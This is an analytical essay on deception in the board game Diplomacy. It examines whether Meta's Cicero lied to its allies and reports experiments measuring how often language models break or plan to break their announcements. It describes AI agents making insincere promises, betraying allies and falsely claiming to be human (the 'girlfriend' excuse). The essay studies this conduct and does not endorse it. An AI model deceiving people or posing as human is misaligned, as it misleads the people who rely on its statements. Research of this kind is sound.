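A demilitarised zone, or DMZ, is a set of provinces that both players agree to stay out of. Germany agreed to a DMZ with France, then broke the agreement by moving into the Ruhr. One player had asked, "Can we also start DMZing our border?", and the other had promised to stay in Belgium and not move any further. Players may disagree about which provinces a "border" includes, but the Ruhr lies between Belgium and Germany's home centres, so Germany could hardly have thought the agreement didn't cover it.

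Even a move into the zone isn't always a breach. When two equally strong units move into the same empty province, both fail and the province stays empty. Allies sometimes arrange this, called a bounce, to keep everyone out. In another game, Austria asked England, "Was the bounce in EC planned?", because the collision in the English Channel could have been a fight or an arrangement.

Non-aggression pacts last longer than a turn, which makes them hard to score. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four language models and counted these pacts separately. The models broke between 19% and 49% of the pacts, compared with between 60% and 78% of their promises to join an attack. The judge model checked each promise only against the orders for the turn in which it was made, so a promise of peace counted as kept even if the model attacked two turns later, unless the model had repeated the promise.

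The mix of promises also affects how reliable a player looks. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's promises were of neutrality or non-aggression, while almost half of Kimi K2's were to join attacks. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi but still broken each kind as often as it did, its overall rate of broken promises would have been five or six percentage points higher.

A statement of general loyalty, such as "I'm with you", is the vaguest kind. It surely rules out attacking the listener that turn. It may or may not rule out staying neutral when a third player attacks, or passing on the listener's plans. It can't mean "for the rest of the game", because every player would rather win alone and all of them know it. It most reasonably means that the speaker is on the listener's side for now and has no plan to attack. This is a claim about the present, so it can be false when the speaker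 makes it, even though no particular order would break it.

"Yeah it would be great if we team up" is a weaker statement, because it expresses only a wish. Austria had asked England whether Germany would work with it against France, so the "we" in England's reply could mean England and Germany or England and Austria. Wongkamjan and colleagues present the exchange as one in which Austria deceived England about an alliance, but both of Austria's messages in it are questions, and a question can't be a lie on the usual definition. If Austria deceived England here, it must have done so by seeming friendly or by not correcting England's hopes.

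### Conditions and short answers

A player can respond warmly to an offer of alliance while promising very little. In one game, Turkey, played by Cicero, asked Italy whether it would be interested in working together. Italy replied, "Of course!", and said it was open to working with Turkey against Austria as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy didn't say how many would be too many, and being "open to" an alliance is less than joining one, so it would have broken no promise by doing nothing against Austria that turn. Wongkamjan and colleagues nevertheless count the reply as deceptive. They are right if Italy had already decided to work against Turkey, since it would then have been lying about being open to an alliance, but comparing messages with moves could not show that.

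Conditions cause a problem in Diplomacy because everyone writes orders at the same time. The player who offered to move on Picardy "only if" the listener moved on Belgium couldn't wait to see whether the listener did, so in practice the condition had to be that the listener *agreed* to move. The sender marked this message as a lie, but the lie could have been in either half. The sender may never have meant to move on Picardy, or may have meant to move there anyway and invented the condition to get the listener into Belgium. In the second case, if both players made the moves they had discussed, their orders would not reveal the lie.

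The conditional retreat that the parser misread has two conditions. Turkey's help depended on Italy's retreat, and Italy would retreat only if another player dislodged its unit. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the unit in Serbia as Turkish, although Turkey's message implies that it was Italian. Players order retreats after they have revealed their moves, so an observer checking whether Italy kept its promise would need to look at its retreat orders rather than its moves.

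The meaning of a bare "Sure" depends on the message it answers. If Germany asks for support and England says "Sure", England has promised support. But when Germany announced that it would try to move to the English Channel and England answered "Sure", England promised at most not to get in the way, and may only have meant that it had read the message.

### How many lies are about loyalty

The keyword sorting of the 842 lies in the twelve earlier games, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, gave these totals.

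| Category | Words that identify it | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of these | 459 |

The categories add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unaccounted for.

The figure of 28 mostly reflects the choice of listed words, so it is weak evidence that players rarely lie about loyalty. "I'm with you" and "it would be great if we team up" contain none of those words, so they would count as "other". A message that contains words from more than one list goes into only one category, and deceptive moves take priority. One German player called the recipient "a trustful neighbor" with whom it could share victory, but the same message promised several moves, so it counts as a lie about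 moves. An Italian player claimed to be willing to work with anybody but also apologised for replying late, and that message is listed as a false excuse. Errors also go in the other direction, as one example given of feigned loyalty is mainly a demand that the recipient give something back to earn the sender's trust.

The number of lies about loyalty could therefore be much higher than 28. Only about a third of all the lies mentioned an order, so even a perfect test of promised moves would miss most of the others.

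### Alliances defined by what players do

Since alliance talk is so vague, a researcher could ignore it and define an alliance by how two players treat each other. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) did this in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, using 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. They counted supporting another player's unit as an act of friendship, and invading that player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as an act of hostility. They left out bounces in empty provinces because allies sometimes arrange them.

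A stable friendship required at least two consecutive friendly acts, with each side helping the other, over at least three turns. No more than five turns could pass between one friendly act and the next. A betrayal occurred when such a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever committed the first.

Friendships turned into hostility about five times as often as hostility turned into friendship. A friendship two turns old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten turns or more. England can better judge how long "I'm with you" is likely to hold from these figures than from the statement itself.

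Niculae and colleagues then asked whether the betrayer's language showed signs of the coming betrayal. In one game, Germany proposed a joint campaign, and Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through," then immediately invaded German territory. To see whether such enthusiasm was typical, the researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length that began at a similar point in the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim still seemed to suspect nothing.

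Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships and talked less about future plans than their victims did. A program using these and other cues could tell whether a turn came from a friendship that ended in betrayal or one that lasted 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "lasting".

A second program's task was to identify the turn just before the last friendly act, using only friendships that ended in betrayal. These turns made up 14% of the total. The program scored 0.31 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Flagging every turn would have scored about 0.25. As betrayal approached, betrayers became more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests, but these cues are too weak for a player to rely on.

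According to Niculae and colleagues, the programs did better than the human players, who failed to see the betrayals coming. This comparison is unfair because the data include only betrayals in which the victim was still cooperating, so every victim had, by definition, failed to see the betrayal coming. A player who foresaw a betrayal and attacked first would appear in the data as the betrayer.

*It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), a later study of Diplomacy, found that pronouns were important signs of whether a player was trustworthy. Its predictions improved when they accounted for changes in the players' relationship, which suggests that the words alone leave out much of the relevant information.

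Defining an alliance by actions makes clear which orders would break it, but it also separates betrayal from deception. Two players can support each other for years without promising anything, and either can then attack without having lied. The language cues don't establish what the betrayer intended either. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a betrayer may use politeness to hide a plan, but also that a victim's rude demands may lead to the attack by making the alliance less attractive. In the second case, the betrayer may have been sincere when sending the friendly messages.

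### Commitments that players only imply

Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top players who deliberately deceive others without saying anything untrue. Suppose England asks, "Are you going to attack Norway?", and Germany, which is about to do so, replies, "I need all my fleets against Russia." Germany could use them there, but England will infer that the answer is no.

*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) studies misleading answers between people whose interests conflict. Its main example is a court case in which a prosecutor asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. A court convicted him of perjury, and the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that the answer was misleading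 but held that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained implied meaning by assuming that speakers cooperate with their listeners. Asher and Lascarides object that people understand what Bronston implied even if they think he was trying to mislead the court. They argue that a reply to a question normally counts as an answer because that makes the conversation coherent, whether or not the speaker wants to help. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on their earlier work, replies that speakers must still cooperate linguistically even when they want different things. On either account, Germany's reply implies that it won't attack.

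Asher and Lascarides call an implied message *safe* if the listener can treat it as something the speaker is publicly committed to and can't plausibly deny. If Bronston had said, "*Only* my company had an account", the implied "no" would have been safe. His actual words allowed him to say that he had never denied having an account.

They test for safety with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that the speaker likes to mislead by implication. Treating the reply as a commitment is worth 2 to the listener if the speaker isn't that kind of person, and −2 if the speaker is. Its expected value is therefore

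2(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 2 − 4*p*.

Not treating it as a commitment is worth 0, so the listener should treat it as one only if *p* is below one half.

The listener must then consider that the speaker could have given a direct answer and didn't. Suppose England thinks that 30 of every 100 players like to mislead in this way. On that estimate alone, treating Germany's reply as a commitment is worth 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8. But suppose those 30 players would never write a plain "No", while 56 of the other 70 would. Germany didn't write one, so it is one of the 30 or one of the remaining 14. The chance that it likes to mislead is now 30/44, or about 68%, and the value falls to about −0.7. England should ask again and insist on a yes or no.

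England would learn from a direct answer what Germany was committed to, but not whether to believe it. Asher and Lascarides also make this distinction. A witness who falsely says "No" risks prison, while a Diplomacy player risks only a bad reputation, so Germany might lie. The follow-up question is most useful against players who mislead others but take pride in never lying, because it forces them to lie, tell the truth or visibly avoid the question.

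Pressing an ally for details could also harm the alliance. Niculae and colleagues found that victims tended to make more requests and talk more about future plans shortly before a betrayal, and they suggest that this pressure may strain the relationship. But the victims may already have noticed their ally becoming less reliable and been asking for reassurance.

### A vague alliance that ends in a stab

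Suppose England asks Germany where it stands, and Germany replies, "I'm with you." They support each other's moves for two turns. England then sends its spare fleet against Russia, and Germany uses two fleets to take Norway, which neither player had mentioned.

On the view that deception requires an insincere intention, Germany's message was deceptive if Germany was already waiting for the spare fleet to leave when it wrote the message, because it misrepresented itself as having no plan to attack. The message was sincere if Germany thought of the attack only when the fleet left. Liberman's standard requires a promiser to be resolved not to drop the plan for a better offer, which seems too strict for a statement this vague. Nearly every Diplomacy player expects to abandon an ally eventually, and the ally knows it, but "I'm with you" still implies that the speaker has no definite plan to attack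 that ally at the next opportunity.

The broken-commitment test can't determine whether Germany broke its commitment, because Germany's message names no action to check against its orders. A defender of the test could translate the message into a list of forbidden orders, as the Peace contract does, and the attack on Norway would then be a violation. But the result would depend on that translation rather than on the formula. Someone who thought the alliance covered only the turn in which Germany wrote the message would find no violation.

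A definition based on the effect on the listener handles this case more easily, because vague messages can mislead too. England believed that Norway was safe and moved its fleet, which benefited Germany. But two turns of German support probably did more to create that belief than three words did. If Germany gave the support sincerely and decided to attack later, it benefited partly by luck, and calling this deception would repeat the mistake of treating a profitable typing error as deception. If Germany decided to attack while the players were still talking and kept quiet so that England would leave Norway open, its silence was deceptive, whatever Germany had first intended.

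The view that the rules change what a promise means is more plausible for a statement of alliance than for the promised move to Sweden. Players expect alliances to end without notice, so "I'm with you" commits Germany to much less in Diplomacy than it would between friends. England has little reason to complain if Germany changes its mind after two turns. But by writing "I'm with you", Germany still tells England that it isn't currently planning an attack. If it is planning one, it is lying, even though England accepted the risk of such lies by playing.

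## Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Only Germany knows whether it was planning an attack when it wrote "I'm with you". Cicero's plans should be easier to check, because the program computes them as lists of orders and writes its messages to fit them. Its designers at Meta said it was largely honest, but critics who read the game transcripts concluded that it had lied to its allies and planned at least one betrayal in advance.

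*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league that allowed five minutes of talks per turn. Each game's points add up to 100%, and players who hold more supply centres at the end get a larger share. Cicero averaged 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The league's website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers didn't say which games included Cicero until afterwards.

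### From plan to message

Cicero combines a planner, which chooses moves, with a language model, which writes messages. It repeats these steps throughout a turn:

1. *Predicting the others.* A model of human play estimates what each player will probably order, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. The planner then shifts the estimates towards orders that would benefit the player, since people may break promises that go against their interests.
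2. *Choosing its own orders.* The planner picks the orders that do best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what Cicero has said.
3. *Choosing what to suggest.* From the orders that the listener might plausibly give, the planner picks the ones that would help Cicero most. The researchers call the two sets of orders together an *intent*.
4. *Writing.* The language model drafts messages to fit the intent. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the listener's help, for example, a draft may ask for support there.
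5. *Filtering.* Other programs reject drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or would give away too much.
6. *Planning again.* The planner recomputes the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, Cicero's latest plan becomes its orders.

In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero is playing France and asks England whether it wants to stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero plans to move its fleet away. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh instead.

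Cicero's messages about the current turn are supposed to come from the plan it intends to play, whereas a program built to lie could keep a separate plan to talk about. But Cicero's plan may change after it sends a message. Suppose Cicero is playing Germany in the running example, and treat the invented values used earlier as percentages of the final score. While the planner predicts that England will guard Norway, going to Sweden is worth 28 and attacking Norway is worth 27, so Cicero plans to go to Sweden and says so. England believes it and replies that its other fleet is leaving to fight Russia. Going to Sweden is now worth 31, but attacking Norway is worth 35, so the planner switches to the attack. Cicero's promise matched its plan when it was sent, but the plan changed because England believed the promise and moved its fleet away.

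The preference for keeping to what it has said is too weak to prevent this. Cicero chooses the orders *a* that maximise

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is its expected share of the points and τ(*a*) is the probability that the model of human play gives to those orders after reading the conversation. If the model considers Sweden 100 times as likely as Norway after the promise, Sweden gains 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points. The attack gains four. Sweden would have to be about 600,000 times as likely to make up the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves describe the preference as one that matters when several actions have similar values.

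Two further details affect how to read the disputed games. First, the planner chooses Cicero's orders only for the current turn, and for later turns the language model uses a prediction of what people usually do. Second, to save time in the league's fast games, the researchers ran each conversation on its own computer and used one more to update the orders. These computers worked independently, so the one writing to England could have been using a different plan from the one writing to Germany.

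### What Meta said about honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They said that basing messages on the planned orders "maximizes Cicero's honesty", but admitted that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, tweeted that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

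The team repeated this while answering questions on Reddit in December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, one member wrote that Cicero doesn't always follow through but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, who had worked on Cicero and is the champion who said that lying is usually counterproductive, added that it "only ever 'lied' by accident", because its messages matched its plans when it sent them and it changed those plans later.

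According to Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*, the designers chose honesty because strong players use alliances to carry out more complex strategies. Vice called the result "totally honest", which is a stronger claim than the researchers made. They claimed that Cicero was sincere when it spoke, and acknowledged that it didn't always do what it had discussed.

People sometimes lied in the training data, which made it harder to make Cicero sincere. If the researchers had labelled each message with the orders its sender finally gave, the language model would have learned to write "I'll support you" while Cicero was planning an attack. They therefore trained a separate model to work out which orders a message described, and used its outputs as the labels. Before training this model, they removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. To find those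 turns, they estimated how likely someone was to send a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn.

Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data to train the model that produced the labels, which Park and colleagues describe more loosely as training Cicero on that subset. The language model still learned from people's lies, but with labels meant to match what people wrote. In a test on 194 messages, 97% of the labels included the order that the message described, compared with 93% before the researchers removed the suspicious turns from the labeling model's training data.

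Two Diplomacy experts from the team judged unfiltered drafts in 126 situations. They found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that didn't use the plan. Before messages were sent, a filter rejected drafts that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In tests it caught 65% of the drafts that contradicted the plan. This is good evidence that Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, but some could still have been false when sent. Goff's claim that Cicero meant what it wrote is therefore too strong, although any false messages would still be accidents.

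Another filter restricted what Cicero revealed. When drafts differed enough in their likely effect on Cicero's score, the program predicted how the listener would respond to each of eight drafts and discarded the worst three. The researchers wanted to stop Cicero from telling its victims about an attack, which they compared to announcing "Rock" in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Keeping a plan secret isn't lying, but this filter selected messages for their effect on the listener, and a speaker can mislead that way without lying.

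### The promise to England

Park and colleagues read the transcripts and found what they call numerous examples of deception that the original paper didn't report. Their main example is game 438141, which Cicero won as France with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They say Cicero decided with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, arguing that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it was already planning the betrayal with Germany when it approached England.

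*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the opening a little differently: Cicero began by *asking* Germany which of them should move to the North Sea, then agreed to support England there, and finally told Germany to move in, remarking that England thought it had France's support. The essay accepts that each message could have matched Cicero's plan at the time, since the planner might have favoured the invasion, switched to supporting England, and then switched back. But it calls this reading absurd, and argues that what matters is whether Cicero's words and actions together look deceptive and harm another player.

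If a person had sent these messages in this order, few people would believe that the sender had changed their mind twice. It is harder to rule out a change of plan for Cicero, because its planner starts again after every message and separate computers may have handled the two conversations. The order is strong evidence of a plan to betray England, but it doesn't prove that the plan Cicero used to write the promise included an attack. The intent that Cicero computed just before it wrote to England would be much better evidence. If that intent included support for England, the promise was sincere in the sense Meta claimed. If it included help for the German invasion, the promise contradicted the plan and the filter failed to catch it.

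Even on the most favourable reading, Cicero's final message to Germany is hard to defend. By then Cicero planned to let Germany in, and the message said that England expected support. A person who wrote that would know that England was relying on an outdated promise, and would be deceiving England by saying nothing. Even if Cicero's language model only produced a sentence that people often write in such a position, the conversation included the information that England was relying on France, and Cicero used it to reassure Germany without warning England.

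### The pact with Russia and the invented girlfriend

In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. Cicero attacked, and when Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray it.

The exchange shows that Cicero broke an agreement, but not that it planned to when it made the agreement. Its explanation suggests that it attacked in self-defence, but the explanation is weak evidence of why it attacked. Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions, so the reply may simply be what a human player would have said.

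Cicero probably had no plan to keep the peace either. A non-aggression pact normally covers several turns, but Cicero's planner chose orders for only one. It could have planned not to attack Russia that turn and had no plan for later turns. This makes the pact more like the promises of Calhamer's players who agree with everyone and decide later. If a sincere promise requires an intention to keep it, not just the lack of a plan to break it, this promise was insincere from the start. The same applies to an agreement in game 438141, where Cicero accepted a demilitarised zone with England and then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Such a quick reversal would be suspicious in a person, but Cicero could change its plans after any message.

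The remaining episode concerned an outage rather than a move. Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when it came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human.

There is no record of a plan to betray anyone here, and Cicero's design makes one unlikely. An intent contains only orders, so it could neither produce nor prevent a statement about a girlfriend. The language model was trained on messages from people who chatted about their lives during games. The researchers knew that the model invented such details, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through. The message was false and may well have misled the player, but it is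 poor evidence that Cicero used lies as a strategy.

### Broken promises and suspicion

Park and colleagues go further, claiming that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances no longer helped it win. A few episodes selected from transcripts can't show how often this happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues provide better evidence of frequency from their 24 games, based on software that detects broken commitments and on players' suspicions.

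| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments per message | Messages the recipient suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | Not applicable |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another, but it also wrote far more messages than a human player did. Counting all recipients, including other copies of Cicero, the software found 130 broken commitments in 99 Cicero seats and 98 in 69 human seats. That is about 1.3 per seat for Cicero and 1.4 for people, a similar number over a whole game. Both comparisons are imprecise, because about half of the software's flags were wrong and it checked only promised moves, but neither is evidence that Cicero betrayed people unusually often.

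Players nevertheless suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as one another's. They marked 1,005 of Cicero's messages as suspect, about 19 for every broken commitment the software found. In messages between people, they marked between four and five for every broken commitment.

Part of the explanation is probably that players knew a program was taking part and could often tell which powers it controlled. Their guesses had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end. Someone who thinks they are talking to a program may distrust it whatever it writes. Players also have good reason to be wary of whoever is winning, and Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

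Cicero's mistakes could also look like lies. In a test game that Bakhtin and colleagues reprint, Cicero asked Italy to move a unit to Venice, then said it was "not a fan" of that move. Italy protested that Cicero had suggested it. Cicero had made no promise about its own orders, so the software would not have detected a broken promise, but a player could easily have taken the contradiction for deceit. In a survey after the games, players agreed that human players communicated transparently in 45% of responses, but agreed that the AI players did in only 17%.

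Some of the suspicions may have been right, because players could mark lies about alliances, third parties and later turns, none of which the software checked. Cicero's planner did least to support its promises about later turns, so one would expect to find broken promises that the software missed there. The players' marks alone can't establish how many of the 1,005 suspicions were correct, because Cicero, unlike the human players, didn't mark its own lies. But players were poor at recognising one another's lies, so their suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero was dishonest.

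### Facts and definitions

The table applies the four positions on deception to the three episodes.

| Position | North Sea | Pact with Russia | Girlfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception requires an insincere intention | Probably deceptive; depends on the plan behind the promise | No sign of a planned attack, but probably no intention to keep the pact | No promise; a lie only if Cicero could believe the statement false |
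| A broken commitment is enough | Deceptive if Cicero's orders left out the promised support | Deceptive | No commitment to break |
| Deception depends on the effect on the listener | Deceptive if England's trust helped the attack | Deceptive if Russia relied on the pact and Cicero benefited by design, not luck | Deceptive if the excuse won trust and this wasn't an accident |
| The rules change what a promise means | A real promise, but England accepted the risk | A real promise, but Russia accepted the risk | The excuse for lies about moves doesn't clearly apply |

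Several of these verdicts depend on facts that researchers could check. They could look at logs of Cicero's intents to see what it planned when it wrote to England, and at the final orders to see whether it gave the promised support. It is harder to find out whether England or Russia would have defended itself better without Cicero's promise, but researchers could ask the players or replay the turn with programs in their place.

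Meta and its critics disagree less about these facts than their language suggests. Meta's researchers called Cicero honest because its messages came from its current plan. Park and colleagues require an honest commitment to be both sincere when made and upheld afterwards. The pact with Russia could meet the first standard and fail the second, since Cicero may have had no plan to attack when it agreed but attacked later. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that the second standard is too strict, because it would make even a change of mind with fair warning dishonest. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't help Cicero much here, because the essay also says that Cicero never gave such warnings. In the North Sea, by contrast, the two sides disagree about a fact. Meta's defence holds only if Cicero changed its plan between messages, which Park and colleagues deny.

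Even complete logs wouldn't show whether Cicero's plans count as intentions. In another MetaAI_Official reply on Reddit, a team member wrote that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", apart from a penalty for playing unlike a human. Cicero's planned move to Sweden could meet Marsili's conditions for a sincere promise, if a program can meet them at all. Liberman's standard rules out dropping a plan for a better offer. Cicero would drop almost any plan for a gain of a few percentage points, so by that standard all its promises would be insincere, including the ones it kept. Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" is accurate only in a narrow sense, which a player who gave up a unit's turn because of Cicero's promise would not have assumed.

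Under the view based on effects, Cicero's frequent changes of plan aren't enough for deception if, as Artiga and Paternotte hold, misleading people must be the *function* of the behaviour. The planner changes course to respond to new information, and the promises it breaks may mislead people only as a side effect. The filter that kept attacks secret comes closer to deception, because it existed partly to keep listeners from learning something. The case would be stronger if the filter had chosen a message that led England to leave the North Sea undefended.

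After Park and colleagues published their findings, a Meta spokesperson, quoted by FinTech Weekly, said that Cicero was "purely a research project". This fits the argument that there is little wrong with lying in a game, but it doesn't answer the charge that Cicero deceived people. The argument applies fairly well to the players of England and Russia, who had agreed to play a game in which allies may lie about their moves. It applies less well to Cicero's claim about a girlfriend, because players don't obviously agree to let a program pose as a person. The researchers had withheld Cicero's identity from the league partly to see whether it could pass as human, so any complaint about that should be directed at them and not at Cicero.

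## Whether language models intend to break their word

Cicero had a planner that computed lists of orders. Most language models have no such planner and produce only text, so anyone who accuses one of making an insincere promise has to explain what its intention consists of. One approach is to define intention by behaviour, testing whether the program would act differently if the situation changed.

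### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed definitions of this kind in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They draw a game as a diagram of causes and effects, with variables for chance events, each player's decisions and each player's payoffs. In the definitions, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to a small war game.

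- *Belief.* An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- *Intention.* An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be content with the other policy.
- *Deception.* One agent deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the matter, and the first agent does not share that belief.

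In the war game, a signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and a 10% chance of being weak. It knows which it is, but its opponent doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing.

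If the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat, a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, as a strong one does. The opponent therefore learns nothing from seeing a defence. It still thinks the signaller is probably strong, so its best choice is not to attack. Neither side can gain by changing its policy.

When the signaller is weak, its defence meets all three conditions for deception. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed strength, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, because it would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending. It defends to prevent an attack, so it intends the opponent's decision. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong.

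Taken literally, the test also implies that the signaller doesn't believe it is weak, because it defends regardless of its type. This is odd, because the signaller has just observed that it is weak. The definition identifies only the facts that affect an agent's behaviour, and an agent can know a fact without acting on it.

The definitions give sensible results for Germany and England. Suppose England hears the promise about Sweden and sends its second fleet away, but would have guarded Norway if it had seen a German order to attack. England then believes that the German fleet is going to Sweden. If Germany is planning the attack, and wouldn't make the promise if England's fleet were certain to leave anyway, Germany deceives England. If Germany instead mistypes its order, it shares England's false belief, so the third condition fails.

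The definitions also distinguish deceiving someone from informing them. Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training an agent not to deceive. One removed the agent's influence over the other player during training. This worked in the war game, but the agent learned nothing in a second game, where it could gain only by telling the other player something useful. The other method checked each new policy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones. The agent then learned to communicate honestly, but the check had to cover every possible situation, which would be impossible for a conversation in Diplomacy.

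### Announcements the models did not make

Researchers can count broken announcements without knowing what a model would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Shi and colleagues published tests of nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen3 models. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" in a game and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models chose something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

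The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, score the explanations given with 20,428 of these deviations. An explanation got the lowest score if it didn't mention the announcement, and the next lowest if it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any departure from it. For most of the models, most explanations received one of these two scores. Shi and colleagues infer that the models were mainly maximising their payoffs without reflection, rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. This is plausible, but the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model might have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

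It is doubtful that the announcements were the models' own promises. On Owens's account, a promiser intends to take on an obligation and communicates that intention, and these models had done neither. They were more like a substitute player who takes over Germany mid-turn and finds a note saying that Germany has agreed to send a fleet to Sweden. The substitute may have a duty to honour the agreement, or at least to warn England, but would not be lying by sending the fleet elsewhere.

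Models that deviate from announcements assigned to them would not necessarily deviate from their own, though Shi and colleagues argue that they probably would. The researchers assigned every possible combination of announcements, including foolish ones that a model might never have made. For example, in a fishing game where the lake collapses if the players catch too much, models often caught fewer fish than they had been assigned to announce when this would save the lake.

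A useful comparison for the 56.6% is a program that ignores its announcement and always makes the same choice in a given game. Three of the six games offer two choices, and the other three offer six. If every possible announcement came up equally often, the program would depart from half of them in the first three games and five-sixths in the others, or two-thirds overall. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% for every group size. The results therefore look like those of models that mostly treated the announcement as irrelevant, rather than models that set out to break a promise.

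The instructions encouraged this by telling each model that its goal was to maximise its final payout and that it "must make a strategic decision". Each game also lasted only one round, so no other player could retaliate. A person with the same instructions might reasonably conclude that the announcement didn't matter. Even so, the models gave some weight to the other players' interests. They took 72.9% of opportunities to gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

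### Plan, announce, act

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), most of the same researchers let the models make their own announcements. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, over ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, saw everyone else's and privately chose their actions.

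Comparing the three stages gives four possibilities, which correspond closely to the variants of the running example.

| Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | Researchers' label | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest | Germany means to go to Sweden and goes |
| No | Yes | Intended deceptive | Insincere promise that is kept |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation | Silent change of mind, or mistyped order |
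| No | No | Premeditated deception | Planned stab, or disbelieved promise |

Write *p* for the planned action, *m* for the announced one and *a* for the final one. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the plan:

Premeditation rate = (number of cases where *a* ≠ *m* and *m* ≠ *p*) / (number of cases where *a* ≠ *m*).

If an agent has only two possible actions, and both its plan and its action differ from what it announced, it must have done what it planned. An agent with more options might plan to contribute two tokens to a shared fund, announce that it will contribute five, and then contribute three. The formula counts this as premeditated, although the researchers write that they exclude such cases.

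*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports results for groups of five agents that were all copies of one model. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of announcements the agents broke, and the figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
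| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (99.9) | 26.7 (98.1) | 98.4 (99.8) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3 (32.3) | 36.6 (73.8) | 98.6 (100) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44.4) | 65.7 (87.0) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2 (54.2) | 53.8 (89.2) | 10.2 (27.7) |
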